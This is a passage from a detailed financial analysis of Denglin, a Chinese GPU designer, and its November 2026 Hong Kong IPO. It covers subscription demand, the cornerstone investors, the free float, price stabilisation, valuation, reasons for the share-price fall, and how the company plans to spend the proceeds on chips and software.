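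- If retail investors apply for at least 10 times the shares first set aside for them, their share of the offering rises to 10%.
- If they apply for at least 50 times that number, it rises to 20%.

Retail investors would have had to apply for about 3.06 million shares, nearly five times as many as they did, to reach the first step of the clawback. Both tranches therefore kept their original size, and the allotment announcement lists clawback as not applicable. The final figures are the same as the initial ones, although 东方财富网 describes them as the result of a reallocation.

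Other companies can fix the retail share in advance. Nine companies that opened Hong Kong offerings on 30 June set it at 10% with no compulsory clawback, according to 星岛头条's *9只新股赶半年结共筹468亿 「果链」立讯精密集资达242亿* (2026). If Denglin had set aside 10%, the same orders would have covered its retail tranche only 1.06 times.

Two other companies, RelyEZ and the chip-packaging firm Xinde, listed within a day of Denglin. The figures for Xinde come from CNA, and those for RelyEZ come from The Standard's *Chinese energy storage firm RelyEZ jumps on Hong Kong debut*.

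| Company | Retail subscription multiple | International subscription multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Denglin | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| Xinde | 9.84 | 1.13 |
| RelyEZ Energy Storage Technology | nearly 1,389 | 1.3 |

Denglin's international multiple was the highest of the three, but its retail multiple was by far the lowest. Retail multiples can exaggerate differences in demand because brokers lend customers money to apply for popular offerings. Still, few retail investors wanted Denglin's shares, though they were clearly willing to apply for new shares that week.

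### The five cornerstone investors

Five cornerstone investors took 2,798,025 shares, or 45.68% of the offering. They agreed not to sell for six months, until May 2027. The amounts below exclude brokerage and levies.

| Investor | Shares | Amount at HK$231 (HK$ million) | Share of offering | Connection to Denglin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huayuan Management Consulting (Hong Kong) | 1,516,450 | 350.3 | 24.76% | Close associate of an existing shareholder |
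| Judian Investment | 1,000,875 | 231.2 | 16.34% | Wholly owned by Tongfu, which packages Denglin's chips |
| Suzhou Zhongfang Consortium | 151,625 | 35.0 | 2.48% | Controlled by a Jiangsu government body affiliated with existing shareholders |
| ZGD Capital Investments | 67,925 | 15.7 | 1.11% | None disclosed |
| Everbright Wealth Management | 61,150 | 14.1 | 1.00% | None disclosed |
| Total | 2,798,025 | 646.3 | 45.68% | |

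Huayuan is probably a vehicle of Oriza, the Suzhou state investor, which also bought shares in the offering. 中金在线 identifies Judian as a Tongfu subsidiary.

Hong Kong's rules restrict share purchases by existing shareholders and their associates, who might otherwise get better treatment than outsiders. The exchange waived this restriction for Huayuan and Zhongfang.

Investors with a connection to Denglin bought 95% of the cornerstone shares. The two without a disclosed connection bought only HK$29.8 million worth, or 2.1% of the offering. A large cornerstone commitment usually reassures other buyers that professional investors have examined the company and accepted the price. This one is weaker evidence of that, because Oriza had reason to support its earlier investment and Tongfu had reason to keep Denglin as a customer. Their decision to buy may still be informative, since Tongfu, for instance,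 can see how many chips Denglin sends for packaging.

### How much did other international investors want?

Denglin placed the international tranche with 37 buyers, including the five cornerstones. Orders came to 1.34 times the 5,818,750 shares available, or about 7.80 million shares. Cornerstone orders normally count towards this multiple. They are also normally filled in full, so subtracting them from both orders and supply gives the demand from everyone else:

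(7.80 million − 2.80 million) / (5.82 million − 2.80 million) = 1.65.

The other 32 buyers, together with any investors who received nothing, therefore ordered about 5.0 million shares when 3.02 million were available. Demand was stronger than the headline figure suggests, but it left little room for a higher price, because some investors limit the price they will pay and others order more than they want, expecting to receive only part of it.

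A higher price would also have reduced the number of shares the cornerstones took if they had committed fixed sums, as cornerstones usually do. ZGD Capital's purchase comes to almost exactly US$2 million, which suggests that it did. At HK$288, the five investors' HK$646 million would have bought about 554,000 fewer shares. Denglin would then have failed to fill the international tranche if just 29% of the other orders had dropped out.

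Some of the remaining buyers were companies related to the brokers selling the shares. Under the rules, these are "connected clients", and the exchange must approve their allotments. The announcement lists six, which together received 1,484,875 shares, or 24.2% of the offering. The largest was Bocom International Trust, with 857,150 shares worth HK$198 million. Bocom International Securities, part of the same banking group, was one of the offering's coordinators.

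Buyers connected to Denglin or its brokers took about 68% of the offering, so at most about 32% went to clearly independent investors. A connected client may be buying for outside customers, so purchases by connected clients do not show that the brokers used their own money to fill gaps in demand.

### Shares free to trade on the first day

Only shares that their owners may sell count towards the free float. Denglin's earlier shareholders have to wait at least a year, and the cornerstones six months. That left

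6,125,000 − 2,798,025 = 3,326,975 shares,

worth HK$769 million at the offer price. They made up 5.5% of the company, although nearly all its shares are now H shares.

Hong Kong requires a new listing to have a free float of at least 10% of the listed class or HK$600 million. Denglin relied on the second test. At HK$231 a share, its free float exceeded the minimum by HK$169 million, so it would have fallen short if cornerstone investors had taken about 730,000 more shares.

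A small free float can make a share price volatile, because few shares are for sale and few investors are ready to buy when someone wants to sell. Denglin warned of this in its allotment announcement, saying that even small trades could move the price substantially.

### The banks and the over-allotment option

The sponsors were CITIC Securities (Hong Kong), China Securities (International) Corporate Finance and BOCI Asia. CLSA, part of the CITIC Securities group, was the stabilising manager, which allowed it to support the share price in the first weeks of trading. Another dozen firms, including the online brokers Futu and Tiger, helped sell the shares.

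The over-allotment option covered up to 918,750 more shares. The banks initially sold investors 612,500 extra shares, two-thirds of the maximum, and had to obtain the same number later. If the price had risen above HK$231, they could have used the option to buy new shares from Denglin at that price, which would have brought the company another HK$141.5 million before costs.

The share price fell, so the banks bought existing shares in the market instead, for HK$158 to HK$229 each. The option expired unused on 5 December, according to 东方财富网, so Denglin received no extra money and the number of shares stayed at 60,827,518.

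The 612,500 shares equalled 18% of the free float, which made the banks a significant buyer. Their buying could slow a fall in the price but not stop it, because they had a fixed number of shares to buy and no duty to defend any price. They also profited from the fall, since they had sold the extra shares at HK$231. Their gain before costs was between HK$1.2 million and HK$44.7 million, depending on when they bought.

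Over-allotment may also have raised the free float at first. Banks often obtain the shares they over-allot by asking a large investor to accept late delivery. If that investor was a cornerstone, which could not have sold the shares, they went temporarily to buyers who could, and the free float was up to 3.94 million shares.

### What was Denglin worth at the offer price?

At HK$231 a share, Denglin was worth HK$14.05 billion, or about RMB 11.9 billion. Only 47 Hong Kong stocks traded above HK$100 at the end of October, according to 东方财富网. Denglin's share price was high partly because the company is divided into relatively few shares, so the price alone does not mean the company was expensive.

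When a company has not yet made an annual profit, a ratio of price to profit is not useful, so investors often compare the company's value with its revenue. The result depends heavily on which months of revenue they use. The last three rows of the table convert revenue from part of 2026 to a yearly rate.

| Revenue used | Yearly rate (RMB million) | Company value as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
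| Full year 2025 | 171.3 | about 70 |
| January–April 2026 | 601 | about 20 |
| January–September 2026 | about 667 | about 18 |
| May–September 2026 | about 720 | about 17 |

The multiple of 70 is based on a year in which Denglin had barely begun to sell its KS cards in quantity. The multiple of 18 is closer to the current business, but investors in the offering could not calculate it because Denglin did not publish its nine-month revenue until eight days after the listing. Their best estimate was about 20, based on four months in which two new customers provided most of the sales. Investors who doubted that those customers would order again had reason to pay less.

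The offering valued the company at 65% more than its RMB 7.19 billion valuation in the January funding round. About RMB 1.2 billion of the increase was new money from investors, so the price per share rose by only 49%.

Sales had grown about as fast. The January valuation was 42 times Denglin's 2025 revenue, but only about 18 times its annualized sales for October to December 2025. Relative to the most recent sales at the time, buyers in the offering paid roughly the same multiple as the January investors. Unlike those investors, most of them could sell on the first day of trading.

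## Why did the shares fall when earlier Chinese GPU listings had risen?

Hong Kong investors had become selective about new listings by November 2026, and few wanted Denglin's shares at HK$231. Most of the very large first-day gains by Chinese GPU companies had been in Shanghai, where new shares usually rise. Other explanations for Denglin's fall, such as its reliance on a few customers, fit the evidence less well.

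### The share price up to early December

The shares fell as low as HK$211 on the first day, closed at HK$213, and kept falling over the next two days. The share prices in the table come from 中金在线, and the prices the banks paid when they bought shares to support the market come from 东方财富网.

| Date | Price (HK$) | Change from offer price | Value of the company (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November, close | 213 | −7.8% | 13.0 |
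| 12 November, low | 197 | −14.7% | 12.0 |
| 18 November, close | about 193 | −16% | 11.7 |
| 19 November, late afternoon | 169.2 | −26.8% | 10.3 |
| Banks' cheapest purchase | 158 | −31.6% | 9.6 |
| Banks' last purchase | 177.9 | −23.0% | 10.8 |

The purchase at HK$158 must have come late on 19 November or afterwards, because the lowest price until then was HK$169.1. The last purchase came after that, by Friday 4 December at the latest, because the support period ended that weekend. The shares had therefore recovered part of their fall by the time of the last purchase. HK$158 was within 2% of the roughly HK$155 that private investors paid in January.

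A small amount of trading was enough to move the price on 19 November. Denglin had published its favourable nine-month update the day before, and the shares opened 9.8% higher at HK$212. They then dropped by a fifth. Twelve minutes before regular trading ended, only HK$5.2 million of shares had changed hands, according to 中金在线. That was 25,000 to 31,000 shares at the day's prices, less than 1% of those free to trade. Yet the fall from the previous close took about HK$1.45 billion off Denglin's market value.

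One day of such thin trading is poor evidence of what investors in general thought of the update. A few holders could have caused the whole drop by selling after the higher opening. The first week's decline is better evidence. On 12 November, turnover was seven times as high, at HK$38.3 million, and the shares also fell.

### Earlier GPU listings

The table lists the Chinese GPU and AI chip companies that went public in the year before Denglin.

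| Company | Exchange | First day | Money raised | Retail multiple | First-day change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Shanghai | 5 December 2025 | RMB 8.0 billion | thousands of times | over +400% |
| MetaX | Shanghai | 17 December 2025 | RMB 4.2 billion | thousands of times | about +700% |
| Biren | Hong Kong | 2 January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion | about 1,900 | +76% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 | HK$3.7 billion | about 413 | +8.4% |
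| Enflame | Shanghai | 11 September 2026 | RMB 6.1 billion | over 6,000 | +179% |
| Denglin | Hong Kong | 10 November 2026 | HK$1.4 billion | 2.11 | −7.8% |

*Chinese GPU Maker Iluvatar CoreX's Stock Jumps in Hong Kong Trading Debut* (Jin and Zheng, 2026) gives the listing dates for the first four companies. The gains of Moore Threads and MetaX come from Chen, writing for the financial news site Bamboo Works. Biren's gain and Enflame's retail demand come from NTV's *Dünyanın konuştuğu halka arz. Hisseleri ilk günden yüzde 206 fırladı* (2026). Enflame's shares closed 179% up, according to Yicai Global's *Enflame's Stock Almost Triples in Value as Tencent-Backed Chipmaker Debuts in Shanghai* (2026). Some headlines report that the shares tripled, which they did only during the day.

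The three Shanghai listings are a poor guide to what Denglin could expect. Companies there often sell new shares well below what investors would pay, so much of the first-day gain corrects a low offer price. Shen Meng, a director at the investment bank Chanson & Co., described buying new shares on the mainland as one of the few ways for investors to earn a dependable return, according to CNA's *Tencent-backed Enflame triples in Shanghai debut as China AI chip bets surge*. Enflame's shares rose on their first day even though Shanghai's STAR 50 technology index fell 1% (Ngui, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Chiphersteller Enflame zündet Kursfeuerwerk bei Börsendebüt in Shanghai*).

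In Hong Kong alone, the first-day changes were +76%, +8.4% for Iluvatar and −7.8% for Denglin. Iluvatar's debut was weaker than its closing price suggests. Its shares opened at HK$190.20, 31.5% above the offer price, according to Lau, also of Bamboo Works, but lost nearly three-quarters of that gain by the close. An investor who bought at the open lost 17.6% that day, compared with 7.0% for Denglin.

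Borrowed money also inflated demand for Biren's shares. By the end of the retail sale, brokers had lent customers HK$459.7 billion to apply for them, according to The Standard, about 80 times what the whole offering raised. Investors borrow like this when they expect to sell at a profit within days, so the multiple of 1,900 reflected confidence in a quick gain more than interest in owning a GPU company.

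Investors still favoured some GPU makers in the autumn. NTV reported in September that shares in Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren had stayed high since their debuts. Iluvatar's shares rose 9.24% on 30 November, when other chipmakers in Hong Kong also gained, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong shares close higher on November's last trading day*.

### Xinde and other listings that week

Xinde, a chip-packaging company that listed the same morning as Denglin, closed 28% above its offer price. The Hang Seng Index rose 0.44% that day and the Hang Seng Tech Index 1.08%, according to CNA's *Chinese chipmakers Denglin, Xinde end mixed in Hong Kong debuts*. So neither a falling market nor a general dislike of chip companies can explain the fall in Denglin's shares.

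Two more technology companies listed on 12 November, and the circuit-board maker Dongshan had listed two weeks earlier. The figures for the 12 November debuts are prices during the day, from Reuters' *Chinese chip firms Hosin, Amicro rise in Hong Kong debuts*.

| Company | Main business | Money raised (HK$ million) | Retail multiple | International multiple | First-day change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
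| Dongshan | Circuit boards | 9,880 | 0.52 | 3.17 | −0.75% |
| Denglin | GPUs | 1,415 | 2.11 | 1.34 | −7.8% |
| Hosin | Memory products | 1,072 | 2.37 | 1.45 | +0.1% |
| Xinde | Chip packaging | 946 | 9.84 | 1.13 | +28% |
| Amicro | Robotics and robot chips | 710 | 13.95 | 1.05 | +70% |

The two companies with strong retail demand rose sharply, and the three with weak demand fell or barely moved. International demand did not predict the result, since Amicro and Xinde had the lowest international multiples and the largest gains. Five companies are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that applicants who receive fewer shares than they wanted may buy more in the market on the first day. Everyone who applied for Denglin received at least one lot, so few small investors still needed to buy.

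Demand for Xinde's shares was visible before they listed. The day before their debut, they closed 14.3% up in the grey market, where brokers let customers trade new shares before they list, according to 东方财富网's *新股定价丨芯德半导体今日上市* (2026). Xinde received 6,276 retail applications, compared with Denglin's 3,809. Its retail tranche ended at 10% of the offering. Even if that tranche started at 5%, like Denglin's, Xinde's retail applicants ordered about HK$465 million of shares, three times as much as Denglin's did.

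The comparison with Xinde is limited because the companies differ in more than their popularity. Xinde packages and tests chips for other firms, so it can profit whichever chip designer succeeds, while Denglin has to compete with Nvidia and larger Chinese rivals. Xinde also priced its shares slightly above the bottom of its range. The comparison rules out a bad day for the whole market as the cause, but investors may still have been wary of GPU designers in particular, or of Denglin itself.

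### A cooler market for new listings

Hong Kong's market for new shares was much weaker in November than when Biren and Iluvatar listed. By late December 2025, 56 companies had listed under the city's revised IPO rules. About two-thirds rose on their first day and nearly 30% at least doubled, according to The Standard.

Retail demand was still very high in May 2026. Leung (2026) reported in *Beijing DeepZero Technology rose 1.8 times on its debut* that retail investors applied for more than 5,000 times the shares available to them in the AI company, which opened 179% above its offer price. They applied for about 2,000 and 3,600 times the shares available to them in two other technology companies that listed that day, and both rose.

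By June, analysts disagreed about whether this would last. Hong Kong listings had raised US$21.6 billion by mid-month, 51% more than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Apple supplier Lingyi falls in Hong Kong debut while smaller listings surge* (2026). Kenny Ng of China Everbright Securities International expected demand to stay strong into the second half of the year. Dickie Wong of uSMART Securities thought the market had cooled quickly and warned that new listings were no longer guaranteed winners.

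Later debuts supported Wong's view. The Standard's *Luxshare Precision Industry leads lukewarm IPO debuts in Hong Kong* (2026) reported that four of seven new shares were below their offer prices on one Thursday in July. One was the electronics maker Luxshare, then the city's largest listing of the year. Hong Kong also faced a record number of expiring lock-ups, the periods in which earlier investors cannot sell. Once those investors were free to sell, their shares could compete with new listings for other investors' money.

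Some investors had also lost heavily by buying popular new shares after they began trading. Manycore Tech, a design-software company that investors saw as an AI stock, rose 144% on its first day in April and then climbed to HK$48.50. By mid-July its shares traded at HK$8.84, according to 鉅亨網's *「杭州六小龍」第一股泡沫退潮* (2026). Investors who bought at the peak had lost more than 80%, although those who bought in the offering at about HK$7.62 were still ahead.

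In late October, two companies postponed their Hong Kong offerings because of market conditions. Wong told Reuters that the AI supply-chain theme had "already passed its most enthusiastic phase", according to The Standard. He was discussing Dongshan two days before Denglin's offer opened, so his comment is evidence about the market rather than about Denglin specifically.

The cooler market is the best-supported explanation for the change since January, and it accounts for both the timing and the low retail multiples of several companies. Some listings still drew strong demand, and RelyEZ's retail multiple was nearly 1,389. Investors had become choosier, so Denglin could not count on a first-day gain, but this does not explain why they preferred Xinde or RelyEZ.

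The wider market's decline explains little of the fall in Denglin's shares. The Hang Seng Index fell in November for the fourth month in a row, its longest losing run in three years, according to 許 in *國策有利藥明康德（02359）*. It lost only 391 points, or 1.7%, that month, while Denglin's shares were almost 27% below their offer price on 19 November.

Investors in AI shares were worried that month that spending on AI would pay off more slowly than they had hoped, according to Christian Stocker, a strategist at UniCredit quoted in 聯合新聞網's *上市不到一周…Anthropic破發 最大IPO案失靈* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned on 23 November, which set off a rally in AI shares. Shares in the American AI company Anthropic still fell below their offer price the next day, less than a week after listing. These events may have affected Denglin's later price, but Anthropic's fall came two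 weeks after Denglin's debut and could not have influenced it.

### Was Denglin too expensive?

In one sense the offer price must have been too high, because the shares fell, but it was similar to Enflame's relative to revenue. Denglin's offer price valued it at about 18 times its annualised revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Enflame forecast revenue of RMB 2.3 billion to 3 billion for the same months, and its offer price valued it at RMB 61.2 billion, according to CNA. That is between 15 and 20 times its annualised revenue.

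The two companies therefore sold shares at similar multiples, but Enflame's multiple rose to between 43 and 56 on its first day, while Denglin's fell to about 14 at the price of the banks' last purchase. Denglin's valuation was not unusual for the industry. The difference may be due to the investors, since many mainland buyers treated new shares as a dependable profit and Hong Kong buyers no longer did.

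A high multiple could still have put off investors who doubted that Denglin's growth would continue. That would fit the weak demand even at the bottom of the price range, though weak demand does not show that their doubts were correct.

### Customer concentration

The press often blamed the fall on Denglin's dependence on a few customers. 中金在线 mentioned that dependence in the headline of its 12 November report on the falling shares, but it quoted no investor who sold for that reason, so the connection is a guess.

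Enflame is a strong counterexample, because its shares nearly tripled even though it relies on Tencent for most of its sales. Investors may have worried less about this dependence because Tencent is a large company and Enflame's largest shareholder, while they knew little about Denglin's two main new customers.

Denglin's nine-month update showed that the company had become less dependent on its largest customers, and the shares rose at the next opening. The recovery would probably have lasted longer if customer concentration had been the main reason for the low price. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because trading was thin that day.

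### Small size

Biren's shares rose 76% on their first day even though the company had earned only RMB 58.9 million in revenue and lost RMB 1.6 billion in the first half of 2025, according to The Standard. Denglin earned more than three times as much revenue in the first four months of 2026 and came close to breaking even.

The small size of the offering better explains how sharply the price moved than why it fell. Selling HK$50 million of Denglin shares would have required nearly ten times the turnover reported on 19 November, which may have kept some large investors away. But Xinde and Amicro raised even less than Denglin, and shares in both companies rose.

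### More GPU companies to choose from

Biren was the first GPU company to list in Hong Kong, so investors who wanted to buy shares in one there had no alternative. By the time Denglin listed, they could also buy Iluvatar, while Moore Threads, MetaX, Enflame and Hygon traded in Shanghai, as 东方财富网 noted in its report on the debut. Iluvatar, which had similar customers and had already traded for ten months, was the closest substitute.

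In December 2025, Chen expected all the new GPU shares to do well at first because investors wanted quick gains, even though the sector looked like a bubble that would eventually burst. Denglin's shares fell on their debut, contrary to that forecast. Enflame's made a large gain even though three other GPU companies already traded in Shanghai, so a wider choice of GPU shares does not by itself prevent one. In Hong Kong, the choice widened during the same months that demand for new listings cooled, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

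## What will the money pay for, and is it enough?

Denglin plans to put 80% of its HK$1,312.4 million in net proceeds into chips and software. The percentages in the table come from the prospectus, as reported in 东方财富网's *新股招股丨「通用图形处理器提供商」登临科技启动招股，拟11月10日上市，一手认购金额7272.61港元* (2026). The renminbi amounts use an assumed exchange rate of RMB 0.84 to the Hong Kong dollar.

| Use | Share | HK$ million | RMB million |
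|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrading and selling existing GPU lines | 35% | 459 | 386 |
| Developing and selling new types of product | 25% | 328 | 276 |
| Software tools | 20% | 262 | 220 |
| Sales and marketing | 10% | 131 | 110 |
| Working capital and general purposes | 10% | 131 | 110 |

Denglin set these percentages when it expected about HK$1.48 billion, so if it keeps to them, each use will get roughly 11% less than planned. 东方财富网 gives no timetable for the spending, but the launch dates of the next chips suggest that Denglin will spend much of the development money before the end of 2027.

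The 35% covers Denglin's next generation of core chips and the Goldwasser series, even though Goldwasser is about to go out of production. Denglin may want to keep supporting customers who own those cards, or to reuse the name. Either way, most of this money is probably meant for the successor to the KS series.

The new products are for graphics, robots and self-driving vehicles. An equal split would give each field about RMB 92 million. Denglin's founders designed graphics processors at Vivante, which should help, but Moore Threads' experience shows how hard the graphics market is to enter. Its MTT S80 gaming card came out in 2022 and at first struggled against one of Nvidia's cheapest cards, largely because its driver software was immature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moore Threads' next 'Lushan' gaming GPU could pack a record 64GB* (2026). Moore Threads says updates later made the card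 3.4 times as fast. The company is expected to present the card's successor on 29 December 2026.

Software may be the best use of the money. The Chinese AI company MiniMax recently adapted its M4 model to Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GB300. Each Huawei chip produced 1,589 tokens per second, as many as the GB300 produced with smaller comparable models, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. Careful programming made up for the much slower hardware. MiniMax did this work for chips from Huawei and Alibaba, but model developers have less reason to do it for a supplier with 1% of a small market, so Denglin will have to do more of it itself.

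### Minsky IV

Denglin's next chip design, Minsky IV, is due in two phases, with phase one in December 2026 and phase two in the second half of 2027, according to RFID世界网. Phase one keeps LPDDR memory and serves the same enterprise customers as the KS series. Phase two should have HBM3e, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, or something comparable. Denglin wants to sell the phase two chip to public clouds and large computing centres for both training and inference.

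No report of a phase one launch had appeared by 5 December. A chip that goes on sale in December must have reached the foundry months earlier, so Denglin paid for most of phase one's design before it listed. The money from the listing matters more for phase two.

Sales may come some time after the launch. RFID世界网 dates the Minsky III design to 2024, but shipments of the KS cards that use it only picked up in the second half of 2025. A similar delay would put phase two's first large sales in 2028. Cloud companies also test a new chip at length before buying it in quantity. Denglin gives these approval cycles as one reason Chinese suppliers have been slow to replace Nvidia, according to 北京商报.

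Phase two needs much faster memory than the KS series has. A stack of HBM3e has 1,024 data wires, each carrying about 9.2 gigabits per second:

1,024 × 9.2 / 8 ≈ 1,180 GB/s.

One stack is therefore 44% faster than all the memory on the fastest KS product, and large AI chips use several stacks.

It also needs fast links between chips, because the largest models do not fit on one card. M4's 2.74 trillion weights, at half a byte each, take up 1,370 GB, which would fill eleven of the largest KS cards. Those cards would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token.

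Training depends on links even more. The chips usually work on different examples and then average the changes they propose to the model's weights. With a common method, the averaging takes about

t = 2 × (n − 1)/n × S/L,

where n is the number of chips, S the size of the changes and L the speed of each chip's link in one direction. For a model with 8 billion weights and two bytes per change, S is 16 GB. The KS20 connects through four lanes of PCI Express 4.0, the standard connection for expansion cards, according to Denglin's presentation. That gives it about 7.9 GB/s, so eight KS20s would need 3.5 seconds for each round of averaging. Eight of Nvidia's H200s, with links of 450 GB/s, would need 0.06 seconds. A training run can repeat this step hundreds of thousands of times. The larger KS cards may have wider connections, but training large models on many chips requires links designed for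 the purpose.

### How far does RMB 1.1 billion go?

The net proceeds equal 4.6 times Denglin's 2025 research spending of RMB 238 million, but its competitors spend more, so matching them would use up the money sooner. The table uses research spending for 2024, which the other four companies gave in their listing documents.

| Company | Research spending in 2024 (RMB million) | Multiple of Denglin's | Years of this spending that Denglin's net proceeds would cover |
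|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | about 1,360 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MetaX | about 900 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Biren | about 830 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 770 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Denglin | 248 | 1 | 4.4 |

The gap in research staff is similar. Denglin has 172 researchers. Iluvatar had more than 480 in mid-2025, according to a company press release, ACN Newswire's *Iluvatar CoreX's Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

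Denglin could narrow the gap for a while. Spending the 80% meant for products and software evenly over two years would add about RMB 440 million a year to its 2025 research budget, bringing the total to about RMB 680 million a year, not far below what Iluvatar spent in 2024. This only works if card sales continue to pay for the existing budget, and the extra money would be gone after two years.

Denglin plans to spend US$92 million of its roughly US$167 million net proceeds on existing GPU lines and software, which is less than published estimates of the cost of designing one advanced chip. The consultancy International Business Strategies put that cost at about US$106 million on a 16-nanometre (nm) manufacturing process, US$298 million at 7 nm and US$542 million at 5 nm. (A smaller number generally means smaller transistors, so more fit on a chip.)

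These 2018 estimates are probably too high for Denglin because they include a lot of software and testing, much of which a company with a working design can reuse. Denglin spent RMB 809 million (about US$120 million) on all its research from January 2023 to April 2026, and in that time it brought the KS series to market. Phase two will be harder because of the new memory and links. If the first version has a serious fault, Denglin would also have to pay the foundry for new masks (the patterned plates used to print the circuits) and wait months for new chips.

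Growth will also use cash. The RMB 110 million set aside for working capital and general purposes is only about half of what Denglin may have tied up in cards that customers have not yet paid for.

### Who can make the chips?

Denglin pays outside foundries to make its chips, but 金融界 names neither the foundries nor the process they use. These details matter because foreign and Chinese foundries face different limits.

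US rules restrict foreign foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that any processor made at about 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. One way to overcome that presumption is to have a US-approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In 2027 the limit rises to 35 billion, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

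Phase one could benefit from the higher limit because it uses LPDDR. Phase two could not if it uses HBM, and 30 billion transistors is few for a training chip. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has 54 billion. Denglin would also need an approved packaging company, which could be a problem if Tongfu does not qualify.

US export rules can also change suddenly. In October 2023 the United States put Biren and Moore Threads on its Entity List, which stopped foreign foundries that use American technology from serving them without a licence. Both companies had far more money than Denglin. The United States has recently tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips again, according to Global Times.

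Chinese foundries avoid some of these problems but have little advanced capacity. They cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest circuits, so they need more steps to make a 7 nm chip, and more chips come out faulty. Denglin would have to compete with Huawei and the other GPU companies for this capacity. Iluvatar also faces supply disruptions and limited access to advanced manufacturing, according to ServerNews' *Китайский стартап Iluvatar CoreX обещает GPU-ускорители, превосходящие по возможностям NVIDIA Rubin* (2026).

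Denglin needs so few wafers that a foundry can easily fit in its order, but the foundry also loses little by putting a larger customer first. A standard wafer holds about 140 chips of 400 square millimetres. If half of them worked and each board needed one, the 3,550 boards Denglin shipped each month from May to September would have required only about 50 wafers a month. With several chips per board, the total would still be no more than a few hundred.

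### Memory supply and prices

HBM may be the hardest part of phase two to obtain. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. Since December 2024, US export controls have covered HBM sales to China, including stacks made in South Korea, so Denglin cannot solve the problem by offering a higher price.

The plan allows for "other advanced memory", which could come from a Chinese supplier. The most obvious candidate is ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of DRAM, the family of memory that includes HBM and LPDDR. *科創板第二大IPO來了！中國DRAM龍頭長鑫科技擬募資295億人民幣 融資客重押這些概念股* (陳, 2026) lists LPDDR5X among ChangXin's products, but not HBM. Denglin could also use many more LPDDR chips, but that would require a larger and more complicated board.

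LPDDR is legal to buy, but it has become more expensive. KrASIA's *Longsys targets edge AI storage in Hong Kong dual listing push* attributes the increase to reduced supply, because the three large memory makers have moved capacity to HBM and server memory. 陳 reports that analysts at China Merchants Securities expect the memory shortage to last into 2027.

Further rises in memory prices could reduce Denglin's profits, as a rough example shows. A KS card sold for about RMB 16,200 in early 2026 and cost an estimated RMB 9,300 to make. If memory accounted for 30% of that cost, a further 50% rise in memory prices would add about RMB 1,400 per card. If Denglin didn't raise the card's price, its gross margin would fall from about 42% to 34%.

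Larger buyers can pay in advance to secure supplies. Longsys, a Chinese maker of memory products, increased its advance payments by almost RMB 3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, partly to reserve production capacity. The increase was three times Denglin's net proceeds.

### Cautious expansion

At the listing ceremony, chief executive Wang Chenhui promised to spend more on research and said Denglin would "prudently expand into broader markets", according to CNA. The order of the two Minsky IV phases fits that cautious approach. Phase one needs no HBM and goes to customers Denglin already knows, so its sales could help pay for phase two. If HBM remains unavailable, Denglin can delay phase two and still have a product to sell.

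New models also still suit cheap cards. In early December, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that would fit on a 32 GB KS20 if each weight were stored in half a byte. Customers content with models of this size have little reason to pay for a data-centre GPU.

Jiang Han, a senior researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, told Beijing Business Today (北京商报) that market share in this industry will depend on delivering orders on time and making products that run reliably. A small company can do both if it limits what it promises.

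The spending plan is less cautious than Wang's words. With RMB 1.1 billion, Denglin intends to replace its main product, enter the public cloud and start work in graphics, robots and self-driving vehicles. Its competitors have more money for each of these. Iluvatar already has chips for robots and similar devices, and it plans a data-centre GPU for 2027 that it says will outperform Nvidia's Rubin generation, according to ServerNews. Even if Iluvatar misses that target, Denglin will probably face a rival in phase two with a larger research team and several years' more experience selling training chips.

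The money should be enough to sell phase one and improve the software, and it may be enough to design phase two. It is unlikely to pay for three new product fields at the same time as phase two. Denglin could sell more shares, but raising another HK$1.3 billion at HK$177.9 a share, the price the banks last paid, would take about 7.3 million new shares, or 12% of the current total.
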